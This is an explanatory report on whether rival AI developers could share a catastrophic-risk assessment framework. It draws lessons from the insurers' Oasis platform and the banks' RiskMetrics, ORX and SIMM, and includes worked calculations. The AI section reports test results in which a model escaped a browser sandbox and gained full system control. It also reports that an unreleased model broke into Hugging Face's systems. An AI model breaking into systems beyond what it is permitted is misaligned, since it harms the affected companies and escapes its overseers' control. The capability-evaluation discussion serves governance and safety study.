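# Shared, Open-Source Frameworks for Assessing Catastrophic AI Risk, Written by Competing Developers

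## What is a shared risk-assessment framework, and how do AI developers assess catastrophic risk today?

A shared risk-assessment framework is a common method that several competing companies write and publish for others to use and change. Here, the companies are developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They would use the framework to assess catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or losses in the billions of dollars. Each leading developer currently assesses this risk with its own method. A shared framework might spare them duplicated work and let outsiders compare models from different companies, but it might also entrench a weak method across all of them.

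Developers have no settled method of risk assessment to adopt. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and suit systems built for narrow tasks. They find unsolved problems in all five stages of risk management: planning, identifying what could go wrong, analysing how likely and how bad it would be, judging whether the risk is acceptable, and reducing it until it is.

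Rivals are usually said to be in pre-competitive collaboration when they work together on methods, data or tools that they all need and none of them sells as its distinctive product. They often set up a consortium, a body that several organisations fund and govern together for a stated purpose. If they make the result open source, anyone may use, inspect and change the text or code, including companies that paid nothing towards it.

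Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or output, or dividing up customers. It also forbids them from exchanging competitively sensitive information, such as costs or release plans, when doing so helps them limit competition.

### The layers that rivals can share

Two companies that "share a framework" may have very little in common, or nearly everything. The table separates the layers of sharing and orders them from easiest, in the first row, to hardest.

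| Rung | Layer | Example for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vocabulary | What counts as "severe harm" |
| 2 | List of risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research |
| 3 | Assessment method | How hard testers must push a model before they conclude that it lacks an ability |
| 4 | Software | Programs that run the tests and record the answers |
| 5 | Data | Test questions, records of past incidents |
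| 6 | Test results | Whether a particular unreleased model can break into a well-defended network |
| 7 | Thresholds for action | The level of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop |

A developer loses nothing when a rival adopts its definition of severe harm, since few customers choose a chatbot based on such definitions. Software and data cost more to produce, which gives developers a reason to share the expense. Sharing test data creates a problem peculiar to AI, because models may be trained on the questions once they circulate, making high scores much less informative.

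The last two rungs of the ladder are harder for competitors to share. Rivals can learn from a test result on an unreleased model what a company is about to sell and perhaps when, and the result may also embarrass the company. A common threshold for action goes further, since it commits every signatory to delay or withhold a product under the same conditions. To outsiders, competitors who agree to hold back products can look much like a cartel. Any joint project, whether run by insurers, banks or AI developers, can be classified by how far up the ladder it reaches and which rungs its members kept for themselves.

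### From a capability threshold to a decision

AI developers today use company safety frameworks, each of which is one developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under most of them, the company defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. It then runs a capability assessment, a test of whether a model has reached that level, and decides what to do.

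OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, recently had to apply the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. The current text is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI was still applying version 2 in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

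OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track, with advice from outside experts and bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. A danger qualifies if someone can trace a plausible path to the harm and tests can measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

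Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level introduces a new kind of danger, and safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

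On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but kept testing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the assessment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material before, so it built a private set of 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and, on the operating system, went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

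On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the "cannot rule out" finding.

OpenAI did slow down after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which resumed on 28 August. But one company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. The 2025 text also leaves the Critical standard for later, so OpenAI had to decide what would count as enough while it had a valuable product to release. It may have judged well,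 but the point of setting a threshold in advance is to make such decisions before there is a product to release.

OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond its written framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that a model must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development, and that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The same month, OpenAI rated the newer GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

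### Where the companies' frameworks agree and differ

Developers already borrow from each other's published policies. In footnotes to its 2025 policy, OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed its five criteria and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examines how far the industry has moved towards a common text by comparing the policies of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

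METR looked for nine elements in twelve policies. All twelve contain safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Capability thresholds, a testing schedule, and conditions for halting a release each appear in nine. Eight give conditions for halting development, the most expensive commitment. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which is the most demanding part of testing, but a reassuring result is worth little without it.

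The companies list similar risks. Eleven of the twelve name biological weapons, chemical weapons or both, and six name automated AI research. Cohere is the outlier, listing malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

Developers' thresholds differ, even for the same danger. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it helps people with a basic technical background create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind considers whether a model adds to the expected harm from attackers with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose testers found that a model made it much easier for someone with little skill to develop and deliver a known biological weapon. That model would be Critical on Microsoft's four-level scale but probably High on OpenAI's. OpenAI can wait until release to put safeguards in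 place for a High model, but must consider halting development of a Critical one. Sharing the test result alone would therefore not lead Microsoft and OpenAI to the same decision.

Developers do not even agree on what counts as catastrophic. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, far lower than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the company's two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

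METR's comparison dates from December 2025, and some of the policies have changed since. Anthropic's early versions set capability levels with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July edition, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in April 2026 and describes them in an update to an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anyone drafting a shared framework would have to keep up with such frequent revisions.

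### What a company would gain by copying its peers

METR recorded whether each element was present, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) tried to measure how much each company had committed itself to. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Each score runs from 0% (the framework does not mention the matter) to 100% (nothing left to improve), and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more checked all 780 for consistency.

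Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, which they call the peer ceiling.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
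|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

This is a fairly strong argument for pooling. The median company could triple its score without inventing anything, and even Anthropic would gain 20 points. The best provisions are also spread across companies. Amazon scores highest for describing its information security, Meta scores highest for its risk models (explicit chains from a cause to a harm), and Naver, eleventh of the twelve overall, scores close to the top for how often it promises to test.

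The figure should be treated with caution, though. The researchers used their own criteria, adapted from a scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had published with others and that draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Other raters use different criteria and get a different order. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while the ratings site AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Because the figure takes the best of twelve scores on every criterion, any overly generous scores would tend to raise it. The scores also measure only what companies promise in writing, not whether they do it. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had committed itself to sharing evaluation results.

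The gap is widest in governance, where a company can copy a rival's audit arrangements or appoint a risk officer. It is narrowest in risk analysis, which would make up most of a shared assessment method, and there even the best practices combined score only 39%. No company in the study stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None published probabilities for its risk models or set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. Companies have little to pool on these points, so a consortium would have to do new work.

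Copying can also lower a standard. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic texts they scored that let each company judge its safeguards against what its competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little to the risk, so it might lower its requirements. If several companies have such clauses, one careless developer could loosen the thresholds of all the others without their agreement.

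## How did rival insurers build a common platform for modelling catastrophes?

AI developers each assess catastrophic risk in their own way, whereas most property insurers once rented the same two or three methods and could not see how they worked. In response, a group of competing insurers, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and brokers built the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, an open platform for estimating losses from disasters such as storms, floods and earthquakes. They launched it in 2014 and still own it together.

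The worst hurricanes are too rare for an insurer to learn much about them from its own claims. It relies on a catastrophe model, a computer simulation of possible disasters and the damage they would do to the properties it covers. Insurers took up these models after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The market then stayed much the same for two decades, according to Dickie Whitaker, who led the Oasis project. In *Oasis model debuts with Australian floods*, he estimated that a typical international insurer spent several million pounds a year on modelling.

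RMS, which the ratings company Moody's bought in 2021, and AIR Worldwide, owned by the data company Verisk, dominated catastrophe modelling. Cundy reports in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study* that almost every firm in Bermuda, a reinsurance centre, relied on these two vendors, and a good proportion used only one.

The vendors' models were sophisticated but closed. Building one means choosing which possible storms to simulate, how to estimate damage from wind, and how to estimate claims from damage. Whitaker wrote in 2014 that insurers did not fully understand how these choices affected the results, even though the uncertainties can compound and insurers have to allow for them when they set aside capital. Outsiders with better science also struggled to enter the market. In Leader's Edge's *Q&A with Dickie Whitaker* (2014), he said that no new company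 had succeeded there since 1994, because a closed system required too many skills in one place. A team of flood scientists, for instance, would also have had to write software that could handle insurance policies.

The founders announced Oasis in 2011 at the Monte Carlo Rendezvous, the reinsurance industry's annual gathering, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe loss modelling framework Oasis launches*. When it launched in January 2014, it had 21 owners, including Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The first models covered floods in Britain and Australia, earthquakes in the United States, North Africa and the Middle East, a tsunami off the Pacific coast of North America, and bush fires in Brazil. Lloyd's said that Oasis had started with perils and places that established vendors did not cover well, so insurers could try it without giving up the models they already used.

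### From a simulated storm to an insurer's loss

*Modelling methodology*, published by Oasis LMF, the company that runs the platform, explains how a catastrophe model works. For hurricanes, the modeller first generates an event set, often by simulating 10,000 years of storms. Each simulated year is a possible version of a year under current conditions, not a reconstruction of a past one. To save computing time, the modeller may merge very similar storms and combine their probabilities.

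The model then calculates the hazard at each site. For a windstorm, this might be the strongest three-second gust at every point on a grid, adjusted for hills and the roughness of the ground. The resulting map is called the storm's hazard footprint.

The insurer then supplies a list of the properties it covers, with each building's location, age, construction, height and replacement cost. A damage function, or vulnerability curve, gives the share of a building's value that a gust of a given strength would destroy. The same gust can damage neighbouring houses very differently, so the curve includes a range of possible outcomes around the average.

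The Oasis calculation engine combines uncertainty about the gust with uncertainty about the damage. For example, a house might have a 70% chance of being hit by a moderate gust in a particular storm and a 30% chance of being hit by a severe one. If it would lose more than half its value in 1% of moderate gusts and 10% of severe ones, its chance of losing that much in the storm is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 3.7%. The engine repeats this calculation for every level of damage, then randomly samples the share of value lost from the resulting distribution. Oasis LMF's *Sampling Methodology* explains that the engine multiplies each sampled share by the insured value, so 10% damage to a house insured for $400,000 becomes a loss of $40,000.

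Finally, the engine applies the terms of the policy. If the owner has agreed to pay the first $5,000 of any damage, the insurer pays $35,000. The engine adds up these payments across all the insurer's policies to get the loss from one storm, then repeats the process for every storm in the event set. The result is an event loss table, which lists each simulated storm with its loss and its yearly rate, the average number of such storms per year.

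### Average annual loss and exceedance probability

Insurers summarise the event loss table in two ways. The average annual loss is what the insurer would pay per year over a very long period. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, give it as the sum, over all events, of each event's rate multiplied by its average loss:

average annual loss = rate₁ × loss₁ + rate₂ × loss₂ + …

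The exceedance probability is the chance that losses in a year are greater than a given amount. To calculate it for single events, modellers usually assume that events arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If events above some amount have a combined rate of λ per year, the chance of a year with none of them is exp(−λ). The chance of at least one is therefore:

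exceedance probability = 1 − exp(−sum of the rates of events above the amount)

Take an insurer that faces only three possible storms.

| Storm | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Chance of at least one loss this large or larger in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | $20m | $2.0m | 11.7% |
| B | 0.02 | $150m | $3.0m | 2.4% |
| C | 0.004 | $900m | $3.6m | 0.4% |
| Total | 0.124 | | $8.6m | |

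The average annual loss is $8.6m. Storms B and C would each cause a loss of $150m or more. Their combined rate is 0.024 a year, so the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − exp(−0.024) ≈ 0.0237, or about 2.4%. Insurers often express this as a return period, here 1 ÷ 0.0237, or about 42 years. That is a long-run average, and two such storms can still arrive in consecutive years. According to Homer and Li, AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, asks companies for their losses at a return period of 100 years for wind and 250 years for earthquakes.

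The formula gives the chance that a single storm causes a large loss, but an insurer can also fail because of several smaller losses in the same year. Homer and Li distinguish the occurrence exceedance probability, for the year's largest event, from the aggregate exceedance probability, for the year's total loss. Of these three storms, only storm C can cause a loss above $160m by itself, and the chance of that is 0.4%. But storms A and B would together cost $170m if they struck in the same year. When such combinations are included, the chance that the year's total exceeds $160m is about 0.6%.

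Policy terms change the figures again. Suppose the insurer buys reinsurance that covers each storm's losses above $100m, up to a maximum payment of $400m. The insurer's own losses become $20m, $100m and $500m, and its average annual loss falls from $8.6m to $6.0m. The reinsurer takes on the other $2.6m a year, which it can use as a starting point for setting its price.

Storm C, the rarest, strikes once in 250 years on average, yet it accounts for 42% of the average annual loss. A modeller who thought it was twice as likely would estimate the average annual loss at $12.2m instead of $8.6m. Past losses can do little to settle such a disagreement, since observations exist only for the more frequent events. Oasis LMF acknowledges that results vary considerably between developers and that users have to rely on expert judgement for the rarer events.

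### What the members share and what they keep

Oasis LMF and its members standardised the calculations and left the science to the companies that build the models. Oasis LMF's *Oasis Model Data Formats* describes the files a modeller supplies, which cover hazard footprints, the vulnerability of different kinds of property, and when events occur. These files identify events and places only by number, so the engine runs the same calculation whether event 17 is a flood or an earthquake, and it contains no assumptions about matters such as how often hurricanes strike Florida.

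| Part | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Calculation engine | Shared; anyone may download it and inspect the code |
| Formats for property data and results | Shared; a cross-industry committee governs them |
| Event sets, hazard footprints and damage functions | Mostly modelling companies, which sell licences; a few are open |
| List of insured properties and policy terms | Each insurer, which passes them to reinsurers when it seeks cover |
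| Calculated losses | Each insurer |
| Prices and the amount of risk to accept | Each insurer |

The formats may matter as much as the engine. Each vendor used to have its own formats for model inputs and outputs, so an insurer had to convert its whole portfolio before it could check one vendor's results against another's. The open standards define one format for property data and another for results. Oasis LMF's *ODS* describes a steering committee of insurers, brokers, service providers and model vendors that meets three or four times a year, while anyone can propose a change publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The broker Aon and four reinsurers, RenaissanceRe, SCOR, Hannover Re and Swiss Re, led the use of the property format in arranging reinsurance, according to Global Reinsurance's *Open data standards in risk modelling*.

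Companies still have to pay for the models that run on the open software. Oasis LMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives guide prices for licences to the most important models, such as those for US hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes: about $479,000 over three years for a small company and $930,000 for a large one, before hosting costs and tax. Whitaker told Leader's Edge that this was deliberate. The core is not-for-profit, but he thought the businesses around it had to make money because otherwise few would build models for it.

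Modelling companies also want protection from each other. Whitaker told Global Reinsurance that when Moody's proposed to offer its customers models from the Oasis platform, it asked for a technical separation so that it could not see its rivals' models directly. Moody's customers send a request and get results back.

Oasis reaches the fourth rung of the ladder of sharing, which is software. Its members share a vocabulary and a way of calculating losses, but they keep most of their data to themselves and make their own decisions on price and risk. Competition law would in any case restrict them from making those decisions together.

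### Who owns the platform and who pays for it

Membership cost £20,000 in 2014 and included direct access to the code and a place in the working parties, according to Carrier Management. Forty firms had joined by that November. Full members, which are insurers, reinsurers, brokers and financial institutions, vote at the annual meeting, appoint the board and direct the strategy. Academic suppliers and software companies can join as associate members, who together choose two members of an advisory group. The companies that bear the losses therefore control the platform. Model vendors have much less say, although they do sit on the committee for data formats.

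In July 2018, Oasis put all its software on GitHub free of charge, as Insurance Journal's *Oasis Loss Modelling Framework Offered Open Source, Free of Charge* (2018) reported, so non-members could use the code that members had been paying for. Large firms kept paying anyway. Intelligent Insurer's *International re/insurers invest $2m in Oasis Loss Modelling Framework* (2021) lists Allianz, AXA, Chubb, Lloyd's and Swiss Re among the companies that, together with the Insurance Development Forum, a partnership that works to extend insurance in poorer countries, committed more than $2 million over two years. If Whitaker's estimate of modelling costs is right, the whole group committed less than one international insurer typically spends on modelling in two years, so letting others use the software for free cost the funders little.

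Open code did not make the members fully independent of the dominant vendors. Many insurers would rather rent a ready-made online service than install software, and the exchange company Nasdaq owned such a service, which ran on Oasis and offered more than 300 models. In April 2025, Verisk (2025) announced that it had bought the service, so one of the two dominant vendors now owned a main route to models meant to compete with its own. Verisk has kept the service open to other modelling companies, but insurers have to trust it to continue doing so. When the modelling company KatRisk agreed to join in May 2026, Verisk (2026) counted more than 20 outside providers and 400 models.

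Oasis responded by launching Oasis Software as a Service, a separate company with industry funding and an ownership structure meant to prevent a takeover (Jimenez-Sanchez, February 2026, *Oasis launches industry-owned not-for-profit cat modelling SaaS platform*). Sibylle Steimen of Allianz, who chairs the Oasis board, said that recent mergers had significantly reduced the choice of modelling providers. Amazon supplies the computing infrastructure for the new service, and Moody's is connecting the service to its own platform, but neither company owns it. An open licence covers only the code, so any consortium has reason to decide early who will own the service that most people use.

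### The warning about misuse

When the first version of the tool came out in February 2014, anybody could use it to build a model. An established modelling firm warned that it could be "open to misuse", and insurers played down the threat, as Risk.net reported in *Insurers play down ‘misuse’ threat of open source cat model framework*. The concern is fair, though the firm had an obvious commercial reason to raise it. An insurer that can choose among ten hurricane models might pick the one that predicts the lowest losses, and an inexperienced modeller could build a model that runs smoothly but produces nonsense.

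*Catastrophe modellers embrace open platforms*, also from Risk.net, noted that wider model coverage would require more validation, the work of establishing that a model is fit for use. Lloyd's and its trade association tried to share that work too. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Oasis Solutions Project* set out to write standard validation protocols for firms that have to justify their models each year under Solvency II, the European Union's rules on insurers' capital. The European insurance regulator told Cundy that the quality of models had to remain central and their number could not be the only measure.

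When insurers misuse a catastrophe model, the result is mostly a bad estimate, which regulators can challenge if they see it. Some tests of dangerous AI abilities might help an attacker, a risk that flood models don't carry because nobody can use one to cause a flood.

### Adoption, and whether results improved

Insurers use Oasis. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Market Urged to Use Oasis Open-Source Cat Models* (2016) reports that the insurer AXA had been building its own models with the software for nearly a year, and that SCOR had commissioned a completely new model for the platform. Actuarial Post's *Lloyd's LMA announce 'groundbreaking' shared service deal* describes how ten competing firms at Lloyd's arranged shared access to one US hurricane model. Whitaker's *Open risk, shared resilience* mentions two uses outside the big markets, a cyclone model for Bangladesh and an earthquake model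 for the Dominican Republic. Credible models are often hard to find in these places.

Most insurers, though, use Oasis alongside a commercial model rather than in place of one. Weatherhead (2017), of the broker Guy Carpenter, observed that companies tended to choose a single main platform because running several was expensive and slow, and that they were considering Oasis as the second. Whitaker told Global Reinsurance much the same in 2026, saying of insurers and vendors that "almost everybody is dominant in one". Green (2026), in *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*, reported in November that reinsurers test their main model against alternatives, which have become easier to deploy. Oasis has made it cheaper to check one model against another, but it has not ended insurers' dependence on two vendors, as its founders intended.

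Regulation may have discouraged insurers from using more than one model. Whitaker told Cundy that reliance on a single model had, if anything, grown over the previous decade, because under Solvency II an insurer has to bear the cost of getting each model approved. The European regulator rejected this, saying that the conditions protect policyholders and that it was exploring the use of models from Oasis in its own work. Both may be right, since approval rules can improve the models insurers use and also make it too expensive to add a second one.

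The evidence on cost comes mainly from Oasis itself. Whitaker forecast in 2014 that an international insurer could save about half its modelling costs in the medium term, and said in 2016 that popular models, such as those for US windstorms, could cost less than half as much as some proprietary ones.

There is even less evidence that anyone's estimates became more accurate. Whitaker says that using several models gives "demonstrably better results" and improves profit, but provides no figures for either. The best quantitative support comes from a simulation by Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and J. Doyne Farmer, reported by Cundy, which varied the number of catastrophe models available to insurers in an artificial market. With four models instead of one, uninsured risk halved, the capital available to insurers rose by 50%, and 20% more firms survived, partly because an error in one model no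 longer affected every firm. The simulation supports having a variety of models, which Oasis makes easier, but it does not measure Oasis's effect on the real market, where most firms still rely on one vendor.

A direct test would take a very long time. If storm C really has a rate of 0.004, the chance of seeing no such storm in the twelve years since Oasis launched is 95%. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance is still 91%. An insurer would therefore learn almost nothing from a dozen quiet years about which modeller was right, although the answer changes its average annual loss by $3.6m. Insurers can check parts of a model sooner. Oasis LMF suggests comparing simulated wind speeds with measured ones, and modelled damage with detailed claims from past storms. Even comparing wind speeds takes expertise, because weather stations record wind at a standard height above the ground, while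 the model simulates it at the surface, where trees and buildings slow it down.

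## What happened when rival banks adopted common risk methods?

Insurers that use Oasis share software but can still disagree about hurricanes. Rival banks have gone further and adopted the same method, data and even formula, so their experience shows more clearly what happens when a common method is wrong. In 1994 the bank JP Morgan gave away RiskMetrics, a method for measuring market risk. Banks also pool records of losses from fraud, system failures and similar events through an association called ORX. Derivatives dealers use a formula called the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM) to work out how much collateral they owe each other. Their trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), owns the formula.

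| | RiskMetrics | ORX | SIMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | One bank | A group of banks | ISDA, with the largest dealers |
| What firms share | Method and market data | Records of losses | Formula and all its parameters |
| Who can see it | Anyone | Members that contribute | Anyone may read it, but users need a licence |
| Why rivals joined | It was free and no standard existed | Each had too few large losses to learn from | Both sides of a trade need the same answer |
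| What each firm keeps | Its positions and loss limits | Its identity and its own risk model | Its pricing models |

### One bank's method becomes the standard

In October 1994, JP Morgan's risk managers published the method they used inside the bank to measure risk. They released a fifty-page document and free data on how much prices in about twenty markets varied and moved together. Banks mostly used the method to calculate value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a given period.

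According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the method rests on two assumptions. Returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the best estimate of volatility is an average of past returns that gives recent days more weight. In the standard daily version, the variance (the square of the volatility) changes like this:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

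Suppose a bank holds $100m of shares with a daily volatility of 1%. On a bell curve, losses exceed 1.65 times the volatility on about one day in twenty, so the bank's value-at-risk at that level is $1.65m. If the shares then fall 3% in a day, the variance rises from 1 to 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.48, and the volatility from 1% to about 1.22%. The holding is now worth $97m, but its value-at-risk has risen to about $1.95m.

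Rival banks could adopt or ignore the method without negotiating over it, and *RiskGrades Technical Document* (2000) says it quickly became the standard for institutions around the world. Regulators helped in 1996, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, agreed to let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate capital for their trading. A bank that needed such a model could start from a free one.

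JP Morgan also benefited from sharing its risk method. By 1998 clients wanted more help than the bank's risk managers could give, and the bank spun the team off as a separate company that sold software and advice. But the team still controlled changes to the method, and users had no vote on them.

By 2001 the company also complained that practitioners treated RiskMetrics, value-at-risk and one particular way of calculating value-at-risk as the same thing. It had concluded that one number from one model was not enough, and recommended stress tests and simulations based on past market moves as well.

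### Pooling the losses themselves

Banks founded ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, in 2002. It covers operational losses, which come from fraud, failed systems, mistakes and lawsuits. A typical bank has thousands of small losses and very few enormous ones, so it can learn little from its own records about the losses that could ruin it. The Basel II rules of 2004 gave banks another reason to join by requiring any bank that wanted to use its own model of operational risk to take account of losses elsewhere.

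ORX members report each loss above €20,000, using common definitions and categories. ORX removes the names and returns the pooled records to the members. Only banks that contribute data can see the records, which makes it harder for a bank to benefit from its rivals' disclosures without reporting its own losses.

Anonymity makes banks willing to report, but it also removes some of the detail needed to explain what went wrong. A fraud at a global investment bank may have little relevance to a regional lender, so each member must still decide which pooled losses could happen to it. In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to replace banks' own operational-risk models with a standard formula. ORX has continued anyway, which suggests its members value the records for more than compliance.

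### Why dealers needed a single formula

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. For many of them, a clearing house stands between the two parties and sets how much collateral each must provide. The rest are uncleared, meaning the two firms deal directly with each other. After the 2008 crisis, regulators required large users of uncleared derivatives to exchange initial margin, collateral that protects each firm if it has to replace the contracts because the other defaults.

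The Basel Committee wrote the international standard with IOSCO, the organisation of securities regulators. Initial margin must cover 99% of possible increases in a portfolio's value over ten business days, estimated from past data that include a period of severe financial stress. A firm can calculate it with an approved model or use a cruder schedule of percentages.

If dealers had used private models, two dealers would have calculated different amounts of collateral for the same portfolio every day, and each would have wanted to hold more of the other's. The Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Streamlining variation margin processes and initial margin responsiveness of margin models* (2025) calls the resulting disputes inevitable. ISDA therefore developed SIMM with the largest banks, in time for the first phase of the rules in 2016. In September, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *ISDA SIMM reaches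 10 years as non-cleared margin model expands globally* that more than 400 groups of companies now use it and more than 40 jurisdictions permit it.

Dealers had to agree on a number before they could trade, which probably explains why they went much further than insurers in adopting common methods. AI developers are under no such pressure. Two of them can rate the same model differently without causing a payment between them to fail.

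### How the formula works

ISDA (2026) publishes the whole calculation. A firm first measures its sensitivities, which are how much the portfolio's value changes when each market factor moves slightly. It then multiplies each sensitivity by a risk weight, which represents an extreme ten-day move in that factor. For example, if a portfolio gains or loses $600,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point that an interest rate moves, and the risk weight is 50 hundredths, the weighted sensitivity is $30m.

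Very large positions get an extra multiplier because they are harder to sell. For shares, commodities and currencies, the multiplier is the square root of the ratio of the position's sensitivity to a set threshold, with a minimum of 1. If the sensitivity is four times the threshold, the multiplier is 2.

The firm then combines the weighted sensitivities. Simply adding them would assume that everything goes wrong at once, so the formula uses correlations, which measure how closely two factors move together. For two weighted sensitivities A and B with correlation ρ:

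margin = √(A² + B² + 2 × ρ × A × B)

Take weighted sensitivities of $30m and $40m and a correlation of 0.5.

| Positions | Calculation, in $m | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both lose from a rise in rates | √(30² + 40² + 2 × 0.5 × 30 × 40) | $60.8m |
| One loses and the other gains | √(30² + 40² − 2 × 0.5 × 30 × 40) | $36.1m |
| In separate product classes, such as equity and commodity contracts | 30 + 40 | $70.0m |

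The last row reflects regulators' decision not to let firms assume that gains on shares would offset losses on commodities. SIMM sorts contracts into four product classes (interest rates and currencies, credit, equity, and commodities), calculates margin for each class separately and adds the totals. Options need further margin because their value also depends on volatility and can change faster as prices move.

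The correlation matters most for hedged positions. If the two rates in the second row turned out to move independently, the portfolio would need $50m of margin and the firms would have only $36.1m. Every other pair of firms with a similar hedge would also have too little margin, since they all take the 0.5 correlation from the same document.

Even so, dealers had to share only the step from sensitivities to margin. Most calculate the sensitivities with their own pricing models, which are valuable and stay private.

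### Keeping the formula up to date

ISDA sets the risk weights using data from one year of market stress and the three most recent years. Since 2025 it has recalibrated the formula twice a year. Mondo Visione describes a full review of all parameters, effective in July, and a narrower review of the main risk weights, effective in December. The version that ISDA (2026) introduced on 11 July used data up to the end of December 2025. All users have to switch on the same day, because using two versions at once would bring back the disputes the formula was meant to prevent.

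Firms also back-test the margin to check whether it would have been enough. In one test, they compare it with the portfolio's actual gains and losses. In the other, they freeze today's portfolio and calculate how its value would have changed over every ten-day period in the stress year and the last three years. They count the breaches, where losses exceed the margin, and rate the portfolio green, amber or red. In the Basel Committee's original version of this traffic-light test, a model meant to cover 99% of days is green with up to four breaches in 250 days and red with ten or more.

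ISDA (2024) requires firms to run these tests on their portfolios every quarter. If a portfolio is red and the shortfall exceeds both €25m and 15% of the margin, the two parties must fix it. The firm that finds the shortfall has 20 business days from the test to tell the other, and both must finish the fix within 40. They can multiply the margin, add a fixed or variable amount, or move the contracts causing the shortfall to the schedule of percentages.

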